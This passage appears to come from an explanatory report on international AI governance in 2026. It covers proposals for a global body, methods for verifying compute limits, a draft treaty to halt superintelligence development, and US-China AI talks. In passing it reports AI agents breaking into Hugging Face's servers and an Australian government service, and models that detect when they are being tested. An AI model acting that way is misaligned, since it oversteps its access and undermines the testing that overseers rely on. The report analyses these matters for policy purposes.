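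The proposals differ in how much power they would give the US government, and only Amodei's would let a federal agency block a release outright. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. It proposes compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could run the tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or it could authorise and inspect private evaluators.

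The government could block a model only for one of these four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Amodei also thinks the comparison with aeroplanes may stop fitting, perhaps soon, if the strongest systems come to resemble nuclear material that could be made into weapons. He would then consider tougher rules. But Anthropic's draft bill in October weakened the power he described in June by leaving the decision to block a model to a court.

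These plans give the strongest powers, testing and restricting models, to an American regulator, which could exercise them because most of the leading developers are American. Their weakness is that other countries would have no vote on which models the regulator restricted, even though their hospitals and banks might depend on those models or be exposed to attacks from them. Chinese developers would have no reason to obey it. The regulator could still become the centre of a wider system if other countries recognised its certificates, much as many aviation authorities have long relied on American approvals.

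### The United Nations and China

The UN has concentrated on scientific assessment and bringing countries together. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The panel presented its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue, where 170 countries took part alongside companies and civil society. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) reports that the dialogue produced some common ground on mechanisms for beginning to govern AI. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, and wrote the article with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora.

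The two also see a basic flaw in the arrangement, which is that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate over them work separately and have no structured way to talk to one another. They want a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations before the next dialogue in May 2027. The UN would also assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the Seoul commitments, the OECD's AI principles and the G7's code of conduct. A trust fund like the IPCC's would pay for poorer countries to attend.

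Finlay and Bogantes Zamora's last suggestion is that a few countries let firms try out new AI products across borders under joint supervision, and publish what they learn. The idea comes from finance, where regulators in several countries already do this for new financial products through the Global Financial Innovation Network. Such trials could reveal where national rules conflict, but they would be of little use for a model that might be dangerous before anyone sells it.

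None of this gives the UN power over developers. The panel cannot demand a company's test results, and the dialogue cannot issue orders. The UN's advantage is that its members include countries that no small group of AI powers would invite.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. As China described it then, the organisation would promote joint innovation, narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and technical standards. The plan offered much more to countries worried about lacking access to AI than to those worried about its dangers, and it did not include inspectors or a power to stop a dangerous model. Basing the organisation in Shanghai would also give China influence over the standards, which is one reason the United States is unlikely to join.

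| Proposal | Main functions | Who would be in charge | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Standards, verification, convening | An institution that UN members would design | Power to block a model |
| Company heads' plans | Standards, testing, restricting models | A US-led body | Other countries' consent |
| UN scientific panel | Scientific assessment | 40 independent experts | A right to see companies' evidence |
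| UN Global Dialogue | Convening | All UN members | Power to make binding decisions |
| China's 2025 proposal | Standards, sharing technology | Member states, perhaps from Shanghai | Inspection |
| Experts' letter of September 2026 | Testing and verification inside companies | Independent evaluators | Any role for states |

The letter in the last row has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators with the access of a senior employee, protection from retaliation, full editorial control over their findings, and no payment that depends on what they find. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears to fall short of full editorial control because the company can still require redactions. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address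 growing risks, expert says* (2026) presents the letter as part of the growing demand for regulation, but the signatories did not ask for a global body.

The signatories call embedded evaluation a complement to other outside oversight. It could also give an international body the reliable information it would need from inside the companies, since the body would struggle to send its own staff into all of them. Evaluators already working there could report to the body if the law or their contracts allowed them to share what they learned with foreign governments.

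### A network instead of a single body

Komaitis, who writes about internet governance, supports the call's requests for testing and independent evaluation but doubts that a new institution is needed. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) points out that nobody runs the internet as a whole. One organisation develops its technical standards, regional registries hand out addresses, and another body coordinates domain names.

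Internet security developed in a similar way. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, companies, universities and governments set up their own response teams rather than a world security authority. From 1990, a forum called FIRST let the teams exchange information across borders. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop in the same way. An evaluator in Nairobi may notice a failure in a local language that one in Silicon Valley would miss, and test results from London should be comparable with those from Nairobi. A network of institutes would also make governments less dependent on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them.

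Parts of the network already exist. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, the two countries' AI institutes plan to share knowledge about testing and the risks of advanced systems. The statement creates no legal obligations, which helps explain why the two countries agreed on it so quickly, even though one had led the call and the other had stayed off its first list.

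The comparison with the internet fails because AI developers have less incentive to cooperate than network operators do. An operator that ignores the common standards loses its connection to everyone else, but a developer whose model fails a safety test gains by keeping the test secret or releasing the model anyway. Response teams could also see attacks on their own networks, while an AI institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer grants access.

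Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. His network would need common standards, accreditation for evaluators and controlled access to models, and someone would have to maintain those standards and withdraw accreditation from careless institutes. His argument is therefore strong against a single world laboratory but weaker against a small secretariat that sets standards and holds national institutes to them. ICAO leaves certification to its members, so it is already closer to his design than the phrase "global overseer" suggests.

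### What existing law can do

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that the industry's own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Lawyers can start before a new institution exists by building on the general principle of international law that a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states.

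Courts and tribunals have applied that principle to different dangers. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. A country whose power grid went down after an attack by a foreign company's model could make a similar argument, especially if the developer's government had known of the danger and done nothing.

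But a ruling of this kind comes years after the damage. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so in most cases a victim could sue them only with their agreement. It is also unclear what reasonable care means for a technology without agreed standards. An international body could help by publishing standards, even if it had no power of its own, because a government that ignored them would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

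The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on legal promises alone. It has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining. An AI treaty without inspections would also depend on trusting its members to comply.

### A body without the United States or China

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), published the day after the call, noted that many people doubt global rules can work if the two leading AI powers stay out. The United States has been openly hostile to the idea. In September 2025 a White House adviser told the Security Council that the country rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the IAEA and later drafted the Non-Proliferation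 Treaty together. The proposed AI institution has no comparable sponsor, though the American and Chinese governments have held their own talks.

Countries without leading developers can still influence those companies because they have customers. Suppose an American company earns $12 billion a year in countries that belong to the body, and those countries admit only models that have passed the body's tests. Refusing the tests would cost the company $1 billion a month in revenue, so it would probably accept a test that cost $50 million, whatever its own government thought. The European Union already has a similar power, since the Commission can order a model off the EU market.

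That leverage has limits. A developer has no commercial reason to submit a model it never intends to sell, and internal models may be the most dangerous. Member countries would also hurt themselves by excluding a model that their hospitals, banks and software companies relied on, and the developer would know it. A threat to exclude a model is most believable if many countries make it together and can buy a comparable model elsewhere.

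The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what countries can do without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the legal trade in these mines almost stopped. However, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all first signatories of the AI call, had left the treaty by January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. Countries that bound themselves to limits on AI might also withdraw if a hostile neighbour gained a military advantage by ignoring those limits.

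A body that the AI powers did not join could still share incident reports, train evaluators, develop tests and set conditions for selling models. It could not verify a slowdown or stop a dangerous training run in California or Hangzhou, which are the functions that matter most for the worst risks.

### Who would gain from global rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently divides the world into five countries that may have nuclear weapons and all the others. Countries without strong AI industries could reasonably fear a similar division, in which the countries now ahead keep their models and an international agency stops anyone else from catching up. The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, objected in March 2026 to treating AI as "a race between a handful of countries or companies" and called for a more inclusive global dialogue.

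The company heads' plans are especially open to this objection. A US-led body that could restrict access could keep a dangerous model away from attackers, but it could also decide which foreign hospitals and software firms received the best defensive tools. American companies would help write the standards their foreign rivals had to meet. This could happen even if no one acted in bad faith, because the people who know most about testing frontier models mostly work for or closely with the companies that build them.

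Leaving AI unregulated would not give the excluded countries power either, since a few companies already decide who can use the strongest models. The September signatories tried to address the concern by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits". Part of the nuclear bargain was that countries giving up the bomb would get help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI body could offer members computing power, trained evaluators and early access to defensive tools in return for accepting its rules. It could also give countries without frontier developers real votes on the thresholds, though countries with them would then be more likely to refuse to join.

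Stan Karanasios, a professor of information systems at the University of Queensland, recommends ICAO and the IAEA as models and considers an imperfect instrument better than "merely trusting AI firms to do the right thing", according to *Human Resources Director*. His argument is persuasive for incident sharing and common tests, where a weak body can do some good and little harm. It is less persuasive for a ban on training, because countries that ignored the ban would get ahead of those that obeyed it. Such a ban is worth signing only if each side can detect cheating by the other.

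## How states could verify an agreement

Some promises about AI are much easier to check than others. If states agree that companies must test models before release, inspectors need the test records and proof that the company released the same model it tested, which they can get by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. If states agree to limit the size of training runs, inspectors must find out what the chips in a data centre were doing for months, and whether several small runs were really parts of one large run. If states promise not to train models in secret, inspectors have to look for undeclared data centres.

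*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, notes that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying.

### Why inspectors would count chips

Chips are easier to track than model weights, and a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Few companies can supply the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

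Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Together they would perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. They would reach 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

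| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁴ | What an observer might see from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | A huge site that is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 289 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

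A stricter limit on training compute is much harder to enforce because inspectors have to find far smaller sites. Exceeding a limit of 10²⁶ operations takes either a large site or a great deal of time, and both give inspectors a good chance of finding the violation. But 1,000 chips can exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a month. Faster chips make inspectors' job harder still.

### Ways of checking

A chip register would record the location, type and serial number of every AI chip, and follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. It would reveal chips that had disappeared from a declared site or a shipment. Tracking new chips is feasible now because few factories make them, but many existing chips are already hard to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They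 expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know which building it is in.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the United States try out these methods while enforcing its existing controls on chip exports. One new idea is to ask owners at short notice to send back particular chips. The paper rates this as strong evidence of where the chips are, because an owner who has smuggled them elsewhere would struggle to return them in time.

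Site inspection is the most mature method. Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superhuman AI. Its *Summary* (2026) compares site inspections to those under the START nuclear treaties and suggests that states could begin them almost immediately. Video inspections are less invasive but provide weaker evidence. Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing, and inspectors can visit only sites that have been declared or discovered.

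Satellites and electricity records can help find undeclared sites. Satellites are already in use and need no permission from the country being observed. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all those below. Electricity records show which buildings draw steady power day and night, but these can also be smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The local utility or government also has to hand the records over. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can mostly detect sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody is hiding them. If a state is trying to hide a site, observers cannot rule out even one with 100,000 H100s, though concealing it would be difficult.

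Features built into chips could report where a chip is, stop it working without a current licence, or let inspectors switch it off remotely. But an owner who extracts the chip's secret key could fake its location, and the owner of a chip already in use could refuse to install the software that adds these features. Chips that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state are probably two to five years away, although weaker versions could be ready within months.

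A simpler measure limits how much data groups of chips can exchange. Chips training a model together must constantly share large updates, while chips answering users' questions need to send much less. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* showed that such limits can separate the two activities, and the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype.

Checks on training records test whether the chips did what their owner declared. Network taps, which are devices on the data centre's cables, record a fingerprint of everything that passes through. Auditors then rerun a random selection of declared jobs to see whether the results match. A small sample can be enough. If an operator disguises a forbidden training run as 500 ordinary jobs and auditors rerun a random 1% of all jobs, the auditors have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of rerunning at least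 one of the disguised jobs.

Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside it are harder to build. Much of the engineering has barely begun. Amodo Design rated only four of the 17 tasks as active and most of the rest as not started or not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source test project.

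One design for these checks, set out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), does not cover undeclared chips. Auditors also need more than the total number of calculations. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals reveal too little about whether a state is secretly developing or using AI in forbidden ways.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no sensor would detect, such as the purpose of a project or a plan to deceive inspectors. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations, includes protections for them among its methods. If 200 people work on a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. But their decisions may not be independent, because a government can deter all of them at once by threatening their families. Some countries protect employees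 who report to domestic authorities, but reporting to a foreign inspectorate could count as espionage.

### A draft agreement to halt development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four MIRI researchers combine most of these tools in a full treaty text (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards it, potentially for decades, while people continue to use existing models.

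| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approved methods only; American and Chinese inspectors must agree in writing at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Connecting more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

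The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as many calculations as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

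Countries would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would monitor the facilities continuously, using cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

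The 16-chip limit is meant to make secret training too slow to be useful. The researchers estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But satellites can reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 chips or more, and a hidden site with 1,000 could break the training limit in a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether states could find sites of that size, and that finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. The agreement would therefore depend on sales records, intelligence agencies and informants.

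A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, but under the draft, an executive council would have to approve it by consensus. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but the other country would have to decide whether to act on that alone.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting a forbidden project. Sanctions could easily be too slow, because a country that expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the draft's training limit the same day. The draft would therefore concentrate chips in a limited number of known places, where other countries could disable them, and provide for switches that would let the council turn the chips off remotely.

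The plan can work only if world leaders become far more worried about extinction than they are now, the United States and China persuade or force other countries to comply, and AI progress continues to require large numbers of specialised chips. The researchers concede that the political will does not yet exist. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers.

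### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slowdown instead of a halt. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit.

| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training of stronger models | Stops | Continues below a ceiling that both countries raise together |
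| Number of AI chips | Modest growth, with possible limits on production | Grows greatly under joint monitoring |
| Research into better training methods | Banned if it could advance superintelligence | Slowed, with the methods made public |
| When superintelligence might arrive | When it is safe, possibly decades later | About 2040 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who worked on parts of the scenario, reports that its authors think the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is less optimistic, leaving about 5% unaccounted for, but governments have sales records and intelligence that outside researchers lack. The monitoring equipment would take another one or two years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has significant gaps,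 so a working monitoring system within two years would be exceptionally fast.

Plan A assumes that some cheating will succeed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. That share of today's 20.2 million chips is about 100,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ calculations in roughly a month.

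A secret project of that size would defeat the draft agreement, because permitted AI would not be improving and the secret project could overtake it. Plan A lets permitted AI keep improving with far more computing power than a secret project would have, and calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not on their share of the total. They have the better argument if the main danger is a model that escapes control, since such a model could do great harm even if stronger ones existed elsewhere. Plan A's argument is stronger if the main danger is a country seeking military dominance.

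The same co-author puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement at about 20%, and cites an estimate of about 50% that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that verification may not be the weakest part of the plan. Plan A tries to limit the damage from a breakdown by having the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. Each country could destroy its chips there before the other captured them, leaving both with only their smaller reserve stocks.

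Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, says negotiations with China could lead to either plan. In an online discussion of the scenario, one of its authors conceded that the halt might be better than Plan A.

### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms would weaken the limits in an agreement just as they weaken the compute thresholds in existing laws. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a result that took 10,000 chips would take about 14 six years later (10,000 ÷ 3⁶), fewer than the 16 that the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the calculations needed to about a seventh.

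The draft would ban research that would make training much more efficient. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and monitor where they work. But it concedes that a handful of people with ordinary computers could develop an entirely new approach. The longer the halt lasts, the more it depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

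Plan A also tries to slow this research, but would publish the methods so that outsiders could judge whether they were safe. A critic in the online discussion objected that a breakthrough would then be available to everyone. Plan A's answer is that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. It aims to finish the most dangerous stage within a decade or two, before small groups can train dangerous models. Neither plan can rely indefinitely on counting chips.

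### Training spread over many sites

A cheat could also divide 10,000 chips among 100 buildings, each too small to identify in satellite images. The chips would have to exchange updates over ordinary connections, which normally slows training severely. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send. But researchers have trained a model with 72 billion weights by compressing the updates about 146-fold and sending them only once every 30 steps.

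Spreading the chips out makes them harder to see but does not reduce the number needed, so chip registers still work. The violator would also have to supply and staff 100 sites, which creates more opportunities for someone to reveal the violation. The draft counts chips in separate buildings as a single group if they work together. This closes a legal loophole, but inspectors would still need evidence that the chips were working together. The draft also bans research into training methods designed to avoid monitored facilities.

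### Computation after pretraining

A limit on initial training could miss much of what makes a model dangerous. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more computing power to reason before they answer. The draft's separate limit on further training covers only some of these techniques, because it doesn't apply to the computing power used to run a finished model.

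Both activities still need chips, so inspectors who monitor every large data centre would at least know where either could happen. Telling permitted use from forbidden use is harder. A cheater could have a monitored data centre generate millions of solved problems, apparently for customers, and then use them to train a better model on a few hidden chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They therefore argue for stopping early, before existing models can do much AI research. That argument is weaker in December 2026 than when they made it, because AI already does some of that research.

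### Trade secrets and military use

Inspectors who can see everything a data centre does could steal the weights of its models, its training methods or its users' private conversations. If inspectors rerun a job on their own computers, they can be sure which program ran, but the owner has to trust them with the program. If they use the owner's computers, the secrets are safer, but the inspectors can't be sure that the owner hasn't tampered with the rerun. Cryptographic proofs could confirm a result without revealing how the owner produced it, but they currently take far more computation than the original job. Limiting how much data can leave the inspectors' computers would protect the weights of a large model fairly well, since copying them would take years, but it would not protect a valuable training method that fits on one page.

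Military data centres are more sensitive still, so the draft would allow fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring there. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, is optimistic that some agreements could be verified, but it expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI inside weapons and other mobile devices. An agreement on training could leave those devices out, because a drone doesn't carry enough chips to train a frontier model, but it would need to cover large military data centres, since a government could otherwise cheat by moving its training there.

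## What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had promised to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government had promised to slow development or admit inspectors, and any agreement to inspect data centres would need the consent of both.

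These two governments matter most because nearly all frontier developers work under one or the other. A rule enforced by both would apply to almost every company able to build a frontier model. If only one enforced it, the other country's companies could carry on as before and catch up.

Chinese developers would not need long to catch up. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate of the American lead. With that average lag, a Chinese developer would match the hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by about April 2027. These estimates are rough because they rely mostly on released models, and Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased ones, as American companies do. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which cannot be recalled once released.

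### The September agreement

Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI returned to the agenda in May 2026, when Trump made the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026) said the visit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by Stanford University's DigiChina, were less sure what the new channels would achieve. The mood was also less friendly than the ceremonies suggested. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo had already accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns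 to steal frontier AI from American companies.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later described the talks as the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported.

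AI came up alongside tariffs and investment. This puts the subject in front of officials close to both presidents, but a trade dispute could also halt the AI talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit later that week. Each government then published its own version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

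| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

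Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". A day later, the Chinese government wrote "AI". This difference probably has little effect on what the talks cover. The word "incident" matters more, and neither government defined it.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which could matter if one side mistook an AI accident for an attack.

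### Shenzhen and the November talks

In a speech on 10 November about what Washington wanted next, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not listed these subjects.

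Exchanging information about testing could help both countries even if neither made any commitments. American and Chinese testers face the same problems, such as models that can detect when they are being tested. Some of the material would be sensitive, though, because a company can also use a good set of hacking tasks to train a model to hack better.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Describing the agreement, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

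The broader version would cover a missile-defence system that has seconds to fire, or a drone that picks its own target after losing radio contact, while the narrower one would probably exclude both. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer must approve each strike or only that an officer must start the operation.

Both versions go further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. The two governments published that statement, but the details of the new agreement come from Bessent. The Chinese foreign ministry's account recorded Xi's call to keep AI under human control but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, since a foreign government cannot see whether a person approved a weapon's final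 decision.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as scheduled for that month, but no session appears to have been announced by early December. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the promised dialogue. If so, the only known result on AI is the understanding about military decisions.

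### An incident channel without a procedure

A working channel needs people to answer it, a shared list of events to report and a plan for responding to warnings. As of 17 November, neither government had made any of these public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists questions that the two countries have yet to settle. It cites people involved in the negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The commentary suggests that the governments first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what to do if one side fails to report. Lawmakers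 in California and Europe had to settle much the same questions and chose quite different answers.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 had entered a Chinese ministry's servers instead, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American spies.

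Suppose there are 100 such intrusions, 50 of them deliberate attacks and 50 accidents. The responsible government sends a warning after 45 of the accidents and a false warning after 15 of the attacks, to disguise them. Without a channel, the victim would put the chance of an attack at 50% in every case. With a channel, the victim would put it at 25% after a warning (15 of 60 intrusions) and about 88% if no warning came (35 of 40).

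A government that reports nothing could easily be acting in good faith, because it can pass on only what it knows. Developers took weeks or months to recognise some of the 2026 break-ins, and no US federal law specifically requires them to report such events to the government, so even a fully staffed channel might have had nothing to transmit. The channel can't work reliably until each country requires its developers to report these events to its own government.

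The California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that his state could build trust with China first if Washington moved slowly. California receives incident reports, but the US Constitution bars states from making binding agreements with foreign governments unless Congress consents, so the state could probably do little more than share methods.

Other countries would also remain outside the channel. An American warning to Beijing would not have helped Australia in June, when one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during training and evaluation. OpenAI, which disclosed the incident, found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

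### Trump, Xi and the dispute over chips

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. These views leave room for a bilateral channel but very little for an international regulator.

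Xi called on the two countries to work together against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. In July he had asked for shared governance rules and technical standards, and China has proposed a world organisation to coordinate them. His position is closer to what safety advocates want, but it also suits a country that is behind in AI and wants more say over the rules. China does not yet legally require its own companies to prevent loss of control.

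The two countries disagree most sharply over chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had added several South-east Asian companies to its export blacklist, including one with links to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

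The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When asked about it on 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

Amodei's plan for a slowdown relies partly on export controls to preserve the American lead. But those controls give Beijing reason to suspect that any American proposal to limit AI is another attempt to hold China back. Freezing computing power at current levels, for example, would lock in the American advantage.

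Washington could offer China more chips in return for inspections, but that offer may be losing value. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own chips, although he thought they were probably many years behind. If China switches to its own chips, foreign governments will find them harder to count than chips made in Taiwan.

Bessent also argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. That may be true of a rule about launching major operations, which requires neither side to give up much. It is less likely to be true of a limit on training, because each government would give up some of the advantage it is competing for.

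### Early arms control or a symbolic exercise

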